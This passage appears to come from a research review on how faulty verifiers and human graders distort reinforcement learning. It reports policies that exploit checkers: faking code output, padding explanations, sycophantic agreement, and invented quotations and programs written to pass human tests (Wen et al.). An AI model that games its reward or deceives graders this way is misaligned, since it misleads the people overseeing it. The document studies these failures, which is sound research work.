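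Systematic false positives did lasting damage. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate rose to almost 1 by about step 50. Nearly every attempt then earned the same reward, so the policy had little to learn from and its accuracy stalled. Another checker accepted any answer containing a chosen word. When the word was "Certainly", the policy opened its answers with it but still did mostly correct arithmetic. According to Gupta and Joshi, its accuracy levelled off at 64.3%, compared with 85.6% under the accurate checker. When the word was "python", the policy wrote code it could not run, made up the output, and ended at 0.6%.

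J does not predict this collapse. The checker still accepted every correct answer, so its TPR was 1 and J was 1 − FPR, which cannot be negative. Suppose 10 of 100 answers contain code, and the checker accepts them all although they are wrong. Of the other 90, 18 are correct, and the checker judges all 90 correctly. The FPR is then 10/82, or 12%, and J is 0.88. But answers with code always get a reward of 1, while the others average 0.2. Writing code is also easier to learn than doing the sums, because the same habit works on every problem, while each sum needs its own calculation. Once all answers contain code, they all get the same reward, so training no longer gives the policy a reason to change back.

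Egashira and colleagues repeated the experiment with many short phrases as triggers. A phrase that was common at the start led to collapse if it appeared mostly in worse-than-average answers, while a phrase common in better answers led to a plateau. Rare phrases from bad answers usually died out before the policy could exploit them.

The initial error rate was also misleading in another test. Accepting near misses only above the true answer, or only below it, halves the range of wrong answers that pass, but it did more harm than accepting them on both sides, apparently because the policy learned to answer consistently too high or too low. When the accurate checker was used on every tenth step, training that would otherwise have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required using it on every second step, and even then the policy usually kept producing the trigger.

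### Wrong answer keys, and how much noise is too much

An error in the answer key falls between these cases. It rewards one wrong answer to one problem, so it does not teach the policy a trick that works on other problems. But if the policy already tends to give that wrong answer, the error reinforces it.

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, planted errors of this kind by replacing correct answers in the key with wrong ones that the model itself had produced. Earlier work had reported that training on entirely incorrect answers lowered performance by only about 5%. Zhu and Kang found that many of those supposedly wrong answers were right. In their own first batch, Gupta and Joshi report, 16.4% turned out to be correct. These had been marked wrong because the original key was incomplete or the comparison with it had failed.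 After a stricter check, training on a fully wrong key lowered performance on mathematics tests by 8–10%. Real annotation mistakes in a task that turns questions into database queries lowered performance by 5–12%.

A fully wrong key never rewards the correct answer, so J is negative whenever the policy gives the answer in the key. Rad and colleagues' formula would then predict collapse, which is far worse than a loss of about 9 points. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) used each model's most frequent wrong answer as the key and found a similar result. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the answers in the key were wrong. Llama models earned high rewards but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had learned the wrong answers. Qwen models can improve even with random rewards, so their improvement here may have little to do with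 the key.

These results seem to contradict *An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough*, a 2026 paper by Plesner and colleagues. Gupta and Joshi attribute the apparent conflict to different kinds of noise. Plesner and colleagues flipped rewards at random, while Zhu and Kang rewarded mistakes that the model already tended to make. This distinction also matters for methods that correct for noise. *Noise-corrected GRPO* estimates the two error rates and adjusts the rewards so that they are right on average. For random errors, this means replacing a reward r with (r − FPR)/J. A related correction failed on Zhu and Kang's data even when it had the true error rates, because an average rate does not identify which answers in the key are wrong.

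The papers' titles also differ more than their results. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, Zhu and Kang's model lost 1.5 points on average when 10% of the answer key was wrong, and 9.8 points only when the whole key was wrong. Plesner and colleagues found a loss of up to 2 points when they flipped the verdicts on as many as 15% of whole groups of attempts, but 3.0 to 4.7 points when they flipped 10% of individual attempts. On these figures, a small share of random or scattered errors lowers scores by a few points in both papers. Neither result covers a weakness that the policy can exploit on every problem.

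### Why false positives usually cost more than false negatives

In Rad and colleagues' two runs with a J of 0.3, the grader that made only false positives produced the worse policy, 14.6% against 16.0%. Dividing by σ may be part of the reason. On a problem that the policy solves 12.8% of the time, the grader with only false negatives accepts very few answers, so σ is small and the gap in advantage, J/σ, is 1.56. The grader with only false positives accepts most answers, so σ is larger and the gap is 0.68. These figures hold for large groups. In groups of eight, as in the experiment, the gaps would be about 0.75 and 0.60. The first drops so much because the grader with only false negatives accepts no answers in nearly three quarters of the groups.

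When a policy is usually right, false negatives do more harm than false positives. By Rad and colleagues' own formulas for late training, the grader that makes no false negatives does better. This might help explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found false negatives more damaging, since school problems are easier for these models than programming ones. So as long as errors are random, neither kind is always worse.

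The stronger reason to fear false positives is that a policy can learn to produce them. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied this with verifiers that grade the reasons for a decision as well as the decision. Their model read cases in which access rules allowed or blocked an action, and had to explain which of ten features had decided the outcome. There were only 124,416 possible cases, so a program could work out exactly which features mattered and give every explanation a true score. The researchers then trained the model with faulty verifiers while recording the true score.

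A verifier is optimistic if it scores explanations too high on average and pessimistic if it scores them too low. One optimistic verifier checked only whether the cited features were enough to determine the decision. Adding features can never make an explanation fail that test, so the policy padded its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three had mattered. The verifier's score ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised the true score to 0.871 on average. Training with a pessimistic verifier, which randomly misread 15% of the features, left the true score at 0.678 in one run and 0.648 in another.

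The total harm was thus about the same in these two cases, but optimistic verifiers did 2.3 times as much damage as pessimistic ones per unit of misleading signal that reached the policy (uncertainty interval 1.7 to 7.3). Arunkumar and colleagues calculated this signal by multiplying the chance that a verifier preferred the worse of two explanations by the share of training steps in which rewards differed at all. Optimistic verifiers reward bad habits that the policy can then learn, whereas pessimistic ones mostly withhold reward from good work.

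In a second implementation, the ratio was 3.2, with an interval of 1.0 to 10.5. The padding verifier also did much less damage there, between 0.02 and 0.10 instead of 0.22, and none of the explanations the researchers tested accounted for the difference. The evidence from this one task therefore reasonably supports the direction of the asymmetry, but not its size.

### When acceptance and correctness part

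A policy trained with an exploitable grader may improve for some time before it gets worse. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyzes this for a fixed verifier that accepts every correct answer and some wrong ones. If the verifier accepts a share A of all answers, and a share w of those accepted are wrong, the policy's accuracy is A(1 − w).

Suppose A starts at 50% and w at 20%, so accuracy is 40%. Training raises A to 70% and w to 30%, and accuracy rises to 49%. Later A reaches 85% and w reaches 50%, and accuracy is back down to 42.5%. The reward has gone up throughout. Accuracy begins to fall when

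A × (rate of increase of w) > (1 − w) × (rate of increase of A)

The left side is the accuracy lost as accepted answers shift towards wrong ones, and the right side is the accuracy gained from higher acceptance.

Two effects change w, the share of accepted wrong answers. Accepted wrong answers contribute to each update in proportion to their share, so, other things being equal, the more there are, the faster they increase. Reinforcing correct answers also affects wrong answers that have features in common with them. For instance, if correct answers have a tidier layout than rejected ones, and accepted wrong answers are tidier still, reinforcing the correct answers promotes the accepted wrong ones even more. With other shared features, reinforcing correct answers can instead make accepted wrong answers less common, and this can outweigh the first effect, so acceptance and accuracy need not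 diverge.

No one can find the turning point from the training data alone. Moya and colleagues prove that a complete record of prompts, answers and verdicts would look the same whether or not some accepted answers were wrong, because the verifier would issue the same verdicts in either case. To find it, someone has to check a sample of accepted answers by other means. For the same reason, no adjustment based only on that record is guaranteed to reduce wrong accepted answers without also reducing correct ones.

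### From planted errors to real graders

In a planted-error experiment, the researcher chooses the weakness. The experiment with "python" showed what happens when a grader has a weakness that the policy is likely to find by chance, but not how many real judges have one or how long a policy would take to find it. Random flips also keep the error rates constant, whereas the FPR of Wang's judge more than doubled during training. Most planted errors depend only on the answer, but a judge that has to solve a problem to grade it may fail on every answer to a hard question. Egashira and colleagues acknowledge that real verifiers may have several interacting faults that depend on the question as well as the answer.

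*An Imperfect Verifier Is Good Enough* itself gives a reason not to generalize too far from random flips. According to Gupta and Joshi, when Plesner and colleagues used an actual language model with 4 billion parameters as the verifier, training levelled off at a best reward of 0.704, compared with 0.871 for a 30-billion-parameter verifier.

Naturally occurring errors can also be milder than the worst planted ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained policies on ordinary programming tests that let some faulty programs through. Gupta and Joshi report that the tests raised the training reward by about 8 points, but accuracy on new problems hardly changed and the false positives did not multiply. Nearly half of the undeserved reward still went to programs with real bugs. These programs were concentrated on particular tasks. Inspecting the tests could have identified those tasks in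 advance, but the average error rate did not reveal them.

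## How accurately students and peers grade each other

In the planted-error experiments, a researcher decided which wrong answers would pass. The longest record of human graders' unplanned mistakes comes from education, where students often mark each other's work without having mastered the subject. Teachers mark some of the same work, so researchers can compare the two sets of marks.

### Agreement with teachers

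Studies usually measure agreement between peers' and teachers' marks by their correlation, which is 1 if the marks rise together in a straight line and 0 if there is no such trend. Falchikov and Goldfinch (2000) pooled 48 studies and found an average correlation of 0.69. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2016), in *Peer assessment in the digital age*, pooled studies from 1999 onwards, when students began to do more of this grading by computer, and found 0.63. Sanchez and colleagues (2017) found 0.68. At 0.63, a straight-line prediction from peers' marks would account for about 40% of the variation in teachers' marks.

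Falchikov and Goldfinch found closer agreement when students gave one overall mark, using criteria they understood well, than when they marked several aspects separately. Li and colleagues found higher correlations in graduate courses, outside medicine, and for individual rather than group work. Correlations were also higher when graders wrote comments as well as scores, had helped write the criteria, and took part voluntarily. These comparisons are between different courses, so they may partly reflect differences between the students, since volunteers, for example, are probably keener than students who are required to take part.

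*Peer and Self Assessment in Massive Online Classes* (Kulkarni, Koh and colleagues, 2013) reports the largest early test, which followed 5,876 students across two runs of a free online course on designing websites. Staff graded 99 submissions and slipped them into the work students were grading, so each submission received about 160 student marks. The researchers then repeatedly drew five of a submission's student marks at random and compared their median with the staff grade.

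The correlation was 0.73, which is high for this literature, but in the first run only 34.0% of the medians came within 5% of the staff grade, and 56.9% came within 10%. In the second run, after the researchers had improved the grading instructions, those shares rose to 42.9% and 65.5%, which left about a third of the medians more than 10% away from the staff grade.

Part of that gap comes from disagreement among the experts. In a third run, three staff members graded each of 50 submissions, and all three came within 5% of the submission's overall grade only 28% of the time. Students were much less consistent, and all the peers who graded a submission came that close in only 4% of cases.

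Later results are mixed. The University of Pittsburgh's *Learning From Peer Feedback and Peer Assessment*, a guide for teachers, says that peer marks are generally valid and reliable at every level if the criteria are clear. In *Self- and Peer Assessment in Massive Open Online Courses*, Admiraal, Huisman and van de Ven rated the quality of peer marks in three online courses as low to moderate. At Spain's distance-learning university, reviewers agreed poorly across 93,334 peer reviews of 27,745 pieces of work, and having more reviewers made no significant difference.

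### What a correlation leaves out

A peer's marks can correlate highly with an expert's even if the peer accepts every wrong answer. Suppose an expert and a peer mark five solutions to the same problem, and the pass mark is 60.

| Solution | Expert's mark | Peer's mark |
|---|---|---|
| A | 35 | 61 |
| B | 45 | 72 |
| C | 55 | 69 |
| D | 65 | 88 |
| E | 80 | 95 |

The correlation is 0.95, but the peer's marks are 21 points too high on average. The expert passes two solutions and the peer passes all five, so the peer's TPR and FPR are both 1 and J is zero. The AUC is still 1, because the peer gave both good solutions higher marks than any of the bad ones.

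A policy trained with GRPO would learn nothing from these five solutions if each pass earned the same reward. If the marks were used as rewards instead, subtracting the group's average would remove the 21 points, and only solutions D and E would gain probability.

Uneven generosity is more dangerous, because subtracting an average does not remove it. If peers overrate a kind of wrong solution that few students submit, the class-wide correlation will barely change, but a policy trained on their grades could learn to submit that kind every time. Correlations from essays and design projects are also a poor guide to this risk, because anyone can easily see much of what separates good from bad work there, such as missing parts or little effort.

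### A true grade, a bias and a reliability

Some of the error in peer marks is easy to correct. Piech, Do and colleagues (2013), in *Tuned Models of Peer Assessment in MOOCs*, analyzed 63,199 peer marks from the same website-design course. They assumed that each mark has three parts:

mark = true grade + grader's bias + random error

A grader's bias is how many points too high or too low the grader tends to mark. The random error differs from mark to mark, and a grader's reliability is 1 divided by the variance of that error, so a reliable grader's marks stay close together once the bias is removed.

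Suppose one student's marks average 8 points higher than other graders' marks for the same work. The model attributes only part of that difference to the student's bias and subtracts that part, because four or five marks are too few to rule out that the other graders undervalued the work.

Estimating the biases requires the true grades, and vice versa, so the program starts from rough values and alternates between estimating the two 800 times. It then averages the estimates from all but the early rounds.

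This reduced the typical error (root mean square) from 7.95 to 5.30 percentage points in the first run and from 6.43 to 4.73 in the second. Correcting for bias produced about 95% of the improvement. Estimating each grader's reliability added very little, and simulations suggested it would help only when students graded more than about ten pieces of work each. The approach may not carry over to other subjects. *Peer Grading in a Course on Algorithms and Data Structures* (2015) reports that machine-learning methods did no better than simple baselines.

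No version of the model can detect a bias that the whole class shares. If every grader's bias were 8 points higher and every true grade 8 points lower, the marks would be the same. Piech and colleagues assume that biases average to zero, so a uniformly generous class looks unbiased.

Averaging grades also doesn't remove an error that all the graders share. Suppose all graders are 8 points too generous, and their individual errors are independent with a standard deviation of 12. The typical error of the average grade is then 14.4 points with one grader, 10 with four and 8.1 with a hundred, because averaging reduces the individual errors but not the shared 8 points.

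Kulkarni and colleagues found that going from 5 student graders to 101 raised the share of grades within 10% of the staff grade by only 8.1 percentage points, from about 60% to about 68%. Piech and colleagues instead treated the average of all the student marks on a submission as its true grade. In the second run of the course, the median of four marks was within 10 points of that average 88% of the time. The median of five marks was that close to the staff grade only 65.5% of the time. Students therefore agreed with their class much better than with their teachers, which Piech and colleagues attributed mainly to ambiguous marking criteria.

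Peers in these data tended to mark towards the middle, giving weak work too many points and strong work too few, which is a problem if the marks are used as rewards. The model also has no term for a mistake that most graders make about a particular answer, so a shared misconception counts as evidence of quality, as it does in a vote among AI judges. Finding such cases requires spot checks by someone who knows the subject better than the graders.

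### Better students and trained graders

Students who did well on an assignment were generally more reliable and less generous when grading it, although the very best students were slightly less accurate than those just below them. Students who graded unusually quickly were erratic and a little generous. On most assignments, accuracy was highest at about 20 minutes per submission. Piech and colleagues measured accuracy and generosity against their own estimates of the true grades, so a student who was right when the class was wrong would count as a poor grader.

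In *Unskilled and unaware of it*, Kruger and Dunning (1999) report a small experiment on peer grading that used questions with known right answers. They gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test with five options per question. Some weeks later they invited back the top quarter (19 people) and the bottom quarter (17 people), and had each person grade five other students' tests by estimating how many answers were correct. The top scorers' estimates had an average correlation of 0.66 with the true scores, compared with 0.37 for the bottom scorers. The top scorers were off by about 1.8 questions per test and the bottom scorers by about 3.5.

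Chen and colleagues' model of grading by solving would predict roughly this result. The bottom scorers had answered 46% of the questions correctly, well above the 20% expected from blind guessing. If mistakes are evenly scattered, the model gives them a J of 0.33, compared with 0.78 for the top scorers, who got 82% right.

The paper is better known for the claim that unskilled people do not realize how unskilled they are, now called the Dunning–Kruger effect. In the grammar study, the bottom scorers were at the 10th percentile on average but estimated that they were at the 61st, while the top scorers were at the 89th and estimated the 70th. After seeing other students' tests, the top scorers raised their estimates to the 80th percentile, but the bottom scorers did not lower theirs, even though they had just read better work than their own.

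Critics object that measurement error alone can produce such a pattern. Test scores depend partly on luck, and many of the people with the lowest scores had bad luck, so a sensible estimate of their own ability will look inflated next to their score. Similarly, if everyone in the grammar study had guessed the 65th percentile, the bottom quarter's guesses would have been much too high and the top quarter's too low, even with no difference in self-knowledge.

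Researchers have since corrected for this by using a second measure of skill. Even after this correction, economics students with weaker grade averages were more overconfident about their exam results. A replication with about 4,000 participants in each of two studies supported the view that low performers are worse at judging whether their answers are correct.

The criticism hardly affects the peer-grading result. Luck on the first test would have put some people in the wrong group, which should make the two groups' grading more alike. But there were only 36 graders, and a correlation over five tests is a noisy measure for any one grader.

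Practice seems to help somewhat. The online course used Calibrated Peer Review, in which students first grade work that staff have already graded. After each attempt, students saw the staff grade and an explanation. They moved on to real submissions once they had come close to a staff grade, or after five attempts. Every student did this practice, so there was no untrained group for comparison.

Kulkarni and colleagues ran a controlled experiment in which they told some of 756 students whether their previous grading had been too high, too low or about right. The typical error was 6.77% for students who received this feedback and 7.74% for those who didn't. Rewriting the marking criteria between runs of the course lowered the error more, from 12.4% to 9.9%, although that comparison involves different students. Students' agreement with staff grades rose over the first four assignments but fell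 on the fifth.

### Deciding whether a proof is valid

Judging a mathematical proof is much closer to rewarding correct reasoning than marking a website, which involves taste, because the grader has to decide whether an argument establishes its conclusion. In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts* (Selden and Selden, 2003), eight undergraduates read four short arguments by other students. All four were meant to prove that if n² is divisible by 3, then so is n, but only one did.

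Of the 32 first judgments, 15 were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were "unsure". The researchers compare this to chance, which is a little harsh because 15 of the 23 definite judgments were right. But the students had accepted invalid arguments in 8 of 24 cases. They then answered an interviewer's questions, reread the arguments and had to decide whether each was valid. The interviewer never told them which arguments were valid. This time 26 of the 32 judgments were right. The students accepted the valid proof in all 8 cases and invalid arguments in 6 of 24. J, the measure used for AI judges, rose from 0.29 to 0.75.

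Only two of the eight students had managed to prove the theorem themselves. Even if those two made no mistakes at the end, the other six got at least 18 of their 24 final judgments right, so they could often judge a proof they could not have written. But only one of the arguments was valid, and an expert prompted the students to look again, so the result is weak evidence of how well they would do alone.

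Most of the students checked one line at a time and noticed slips in notation and algebra, but rarely asked whether the argument as a whole proved the right thing. One of the invalid arguments assumed that n² was a multiple of 3 and immediately wrote n = 3m, which is what it was supposed to prove. The algebra after that step was correct. At first, four students accepted this argument and only two rejected it. One student later wrote that it was "the easiest for me to understand". Several of the students judged whether an argument was correct mainly by whether they felt they understood it.

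Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians.

| Argument | Accepted by students | Accepted by mathematicians |
|---|---|---|
| Three arguments with clear mistakes | 28 of 54 readings | 0 of 36 readings |
| The valid proof from the earlier study | 11 of 18 | 7 of 12 |
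| An argument that skips the essential step | 4 of 18 | 5 of 12 |
| A proof about the integral of 1/x | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |

The students accepted clearly mistaken arguments 52% of the time and the valid proof 61% of the time, which gives a J of 0.09. The comparison included only one valid proof, so this figure is rough. Still, these students would have been close to useless as a source of rewards, even though they had passed two semesters of proof-based courses.

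One of the clearly mistaken arguments included the claim that every number that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 has a prime factor that does the same. The number 9 is a counterexample, because its only prime factor is 3. All 12 mathematicians rejected the argument, but 8 of the 18 students accepted it. Finding the counterexample takes only school arithmetic, but the grader has to think to test the claim.

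Eye tracking showed that the students spent 55% of their reading time on formulas, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. Both groups spent about the same total time on formulas, but the mathematicians spent more time on the words, which contain most of the logic. The mathematicians also moved their eyes between lines about 50% more often, mainly back and forth between neighboring lines. In the argument about remainders, they did this especially where a needed justification was missing, which suggests that they were trying to supply it. Eye movements cannot confirm what a reader was thinking, but they fit the interviews, in which students looked for visible errors and missed the gaps.

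### Disagreement among mathematicians

The mathematicians were unanimous only about the arguments with clear mistakes. Five of the 12 rejected the proof that Selden and Selden consider valid, and the 12 split evenly on the integral argument. Some objected to style, while others had mathematical reasons, such as the integral argument's use of properties of e and the logarithm without defining either. Weber (2008) had already given the four arguments from the earlier study to eight mathematicians. All eight agreed on two of the arguments, one dissented on a third, and two dissented on the fourth.

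In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 research mathematicians to judge one argument in undergraduate calculus and found substantial disagreement. Applied mathematicians accepted it more often than pure mathematicians did. Those who accepted it usually kept to their verdict after reading another mathematician's objection, so they seem to have had a different standard for how much a proof may leave out, rather than simply having overlooked the problem.

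In *On mathematicians' disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, Weber and Czocher (2019) asked 94 mathematicians about five arguments. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one but largely agreed that the conventional proofs were valid. Their judgments may also depend on who is supposed to have written a proof. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians' evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians judged identical arguments differently depending on whether the researchers attributed them to a colleague or a student.

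Expert verdicts are therefore a less certain standard than an answer key, and some "errors" by non-expert graders are disagreements that experts also have. Such disagreement does not explain the students' worst results in the eye-tracking study, which were on the three arguments that every mathematician rejected.

### Few marks from changing graders

None of these students were trying to exploit a particular grader. In the website course, at least four randomly chosen students graded each submission, and students could see the marks on their own work but not who gave them. A student who completed all five assignments might have received 20 or 25 peer marks across five different tasks.

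A student who noticed that one kind of bluff had worked had only a few more assignments on which to try it, and might not get the same graders again. Classroom error rates should therefore be compared with those of Wang's judge before training. They don't show how much errors would increase if students, like a policy, had thousands of attempts with the same grader.

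## How fluent and confident wrong work affects human graders

Some of the undergraduates seem to have accepted invalid proofs because the arguments were easy to follow. This suggests that presentation can sway a grader, but different proofs also differ in content. A cleaner test compares ratings of the same content presented in different ways.

### Lectures and equations

The most famous study in this area made no such comparison. In 1973, Naftulin, Ware and Donnelly had an actor pose as a distinguished "Dr. Fox" and lecture on game theory in the education of doctors. According to Armstrong (1980), the talk consisted of meaningless words, contradictions and irrelevant jokes. The actor gave it three times, to a total of 55 social workers, psychologists, psychiatrists, educators and administrators. They found it clear and stimulating, and none realized it was nonsense.

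Nobody heard the actor give a sensible lecture or heard the same nonsense delivered dully, so the study doesn't show how much the delivery contributed. Enjoying a lecture is also different from believing it. Peer and Babad (2014) repeated the study with the original video in *The Doctor Fox research (1973) rerevisited*. According to Education Week's (2014) summary, they found that students may enjoy such a lecture but have no illusion that they have learned anything.

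A controlled follow-up, whose abstract Discover reprinted, varied the delivery and content of lectures for 207 students. When the delivery was dull, students gave higher ratings to lectures that covered more, but when it was lively, the amount covered did not affect their ratings. Students also scored higher on a 26-item test after the lively lectures, so they had some reason to prefer them.

Carpenter and colleagues (2013) had two groups of students watch the same speaker explain a point of genetics from the same script, fluently for one group and haltingly, with notes, for the other. The students who saw the fluent version expected to remember more but did no better when tested. Toftness, Carpenter and colleagues later found the same pattern in *Instructor fluency leads to higher confidence in learning, but not better learning*. These students were judging their own learning, so the results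 are only indirect evidence about how they would grade someone else's work.

*The nonsense math effect* (Eriksson, 2012) used a task closer to grading. Two hundred American adults with postgraduate degrees rated the quality of two published research abstracts from 0 to 100, one about food sharing and the other about the job prospects of former prisoners. Eriksson added a sentence with an equation from an unrelated paper on reaction times to the food-sharing abstract for half the participants and to the prisoner abstract for the other half, so a general preference for one abstract would cancel out.

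| Field of degree | Average gain from the equation | Standard deviation | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other fields, such as education | +13.9 points | 23.3 | 31 |
| Humanities and social science | +6.6 | 21.2 | 84 |
| Medicine | +3.0 | 16.0 | 16 |
| Mathematics, science and technology | −1.3 | 19.2 | 69 |
| All fields | +4.7 | 21.0 | 200 |

The overall effect is small, about a fifth of a standard deviation, but it differs markedly by field. General research experience did not protect people. The equation swayed those who had read over 100 reports at least as much as those who had read 10 to 100. Eriksson cites a similar result by Weisberg and colleagues (2008), who added irrelevant neuroscience to explanations of psychological findings. The addition made the explanations more satisfying to non-experts but not to neuroscience experts. However, people choose their own fields, so scientists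 may differ from other graduates in more than their mathematical training.

### Assertive answers from language models

Researchers can vary a language model's tone by adding an instruction. In an early study, *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) told several models to write either authoritatively or cautiously when summarizing news articles, describing products and answering how-to questions. Crowd workers then marked errors in the responses, with instructions to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers carefully checked a subset themselves to estimate the true error rates.

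| Instruction to the model | Factual errors: crowd | Factual errors: researchers | Request misrepresented: crowd | Request misrepresented: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Be authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Be cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |

The crowd workers reported fewer errors than the researchers in every case. The authoritative responses had the most factual errors and the cautious ones had the fewest, but the crowd workers reported the opposite. A reward based on their marks would have taught a policy to sound confident. The cautious responses tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

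The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction and were testing their own hypothesis, so the exact rates are uncertain. Complex language did not have the same effect. Crowd workers' estimates of factual errors barely changed with complexity, although the researchers found fewer errors in the more complex responses.

A separate group of annotators scored each response overall, and their scores had a correlation of 0.68 with how assertive the response seemed. This doesn't show that assertiveness raised the scores, because good answers may also sound more assertive.

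### When people prefer an answer that agrees

Overall preferences matter because developers have long trained models on them. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate responses, and a second model, called a reward model or preference model, learns to predict their judgments. Its predictions serve as the reward, so anything people systematically overrate can end up being rewarded. This includes sycophancy, which means seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as agreeing with a user's mistake.

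*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analyzed 15,000 human comparisons from HH-RLHF, a dataset published by the AI company Anthropic. GPT-4 labeled each pair of responses on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors, though no single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthfulness also raised that chance.

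Sharma and colleagues then collected 266 common misconceptions. For each one, they paired a response that corrected the misconception and explained why it was wrong with a response that endorsed it. To make the endorsement persuasive, they generated 4,096 versions and kept the one that a preference model scored highest. Crowd workers without internet access mostly preferred the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognize as false. Because the misconception was attributed to someone else, the workers weren't simply rewarding agreement with their own views.

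The preference model used to train Claude 2 (2023) had a similar weakness. On the hardest misconceptions, it scored the endorsement higher than the explained correction 45% of the time. When the correction came without an explanation, it scored the endorsement higher in 95% of all cases. The preference model was trained on both human and AI judgments, so its errors don't directly measure people's errors.

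A newer analysis, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), suggests a weaker and more variable preference for agreement. It used an AI grader to score how much responses in three datasets agreed with the user, and to judge whether the user's claim was valid. The gap in the table is the share of pairs in which people preferred the more agreeable response, minus the share in which they preferred the less agreeable one.

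| Dataset | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Much of the preference for agreement is harmless, because agreeing with a valid claim is right. The worrying figure is the 23.4 for Chatbot Arena, a website where users put their own questions to two models and vote for the better response. These voters may be defending their own views. Annotators for Community Alignment, recruited in five countries for a study of diverse values, slightly preferred responses that pushed back. So preferences depend heavily on who is judging and what they think their task is.

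Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that rewarding agreement with users could mislead a policy in training even when the users are right. If most users' claims in a dataset are valid, the policy may learn that agreement earns a reward whether or not the claim is true.

### Training a policy and grading it again

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) trained policies and measured how well people graded their answers before and after training. In one task, the policy chose between two answers to a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote a program for a competition-style problem, and the program counted as correct only if it passed all of its tests (34 on average).

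For the reading task, 35 experienced English readers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students, had three minutes per answer and could consult the passage. For the programming task, 10 students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes per program and could write and run their own tests. The graders earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an answer came from the policy before or after training. Each version of the policy answered 250 sampled questions per task.

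These people did not provide the training reward because that would have been too expensive. Instead, the researchers trained the reading policy with two reward models, one learned from people's judgments of arguments about such passages and the other from Chatbot Arena votes. For programming, the reward was 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests and 0 otherwise. The researchers used two tests because graders in a pilot had written an average of only 2.4 simple tests per program. The programming reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the graders' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between graders.

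| Task and reward | Change in acceptance rate | Graders' error rate | Graders' FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, judgments of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases, so the judge–truth gap widened by nearly as much as the acceptance rate rose. With the first reading reward, the graders' verdicts became less accurate than chance. Wen and colleagues calculated the false positive rate only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so the increase does not come from a change in which questions it failed.

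The graders' effort did not drop after the policy was trained. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both before and after training, and spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds instead of 540). Most graders were affected, with between 71% and 90% making more errors after the policy was trained, depending on the reward.

When Wen and colleagues instead trained on true correctness, accuracy improved, the acceptance rate rose only slightly or fell, and the false positive rate increased much less. Reinforcement learning alone was therefore not enough to make the wrong answers so convincing.

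### What the misleading answers looked like

Training made the policies' wrong answers more persuasive to graders. Before training, an argument for a wrong answer might start by defending one option and end by defending the other. After training, arguments were more consistent and their fallacies subtler. Both versions invented evidence, but the trained policy's inventions were more convincing. On a question about open-access journals, it defended the wrong answer with apparent quotations about billions of dollars in benefits to the British and American economies. A grader cited these statistics as a reason to agree.

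The programming policy learned to pass the kind of tests that people write. One program passed all four of a grader's tests, and the grader was certain it was correct, though it passed only 26.8% of the full set. The trained policy's wrong programs also had fewer helper functions and more tangled logic, so graders found them harder to read and relied more on testing.

It also made fewer of the mistakes that graders look for first. In one problem, a booking clerk with no money has to give change to a line of customers. The starting policy's program tried to look up customers who might not exist, which the grader easily spotted. The trained policy's program was also wrong, but it avoided this mistake and passed all five tests the grader wrote.

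### Whether the result holds up

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) raise the most serious objection. They inspected the code and found that the reward models for the reading task never received the passage, so these models could score how plausible an argument sounded but could not check it against the text. The code also shortened the policy's copy of the passage so much that, by GPT-4o's assessment, 86–88% of the questions could no longer be answered from it. On those questions, the policy could do little except guess and argue well for its guess.

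Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the Chatbot Arena reward, and the reward rose while accuracy fell slightly, as in the original experiment. They then gave both models the whole passage, switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1, and had the policy reason before answering. With these changes, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it had gone from about 52% to about 50%. When they brought back the missing and shortened passages but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. So the original pattern depended on the older model or its prompt, as well as on the incomplete passages.

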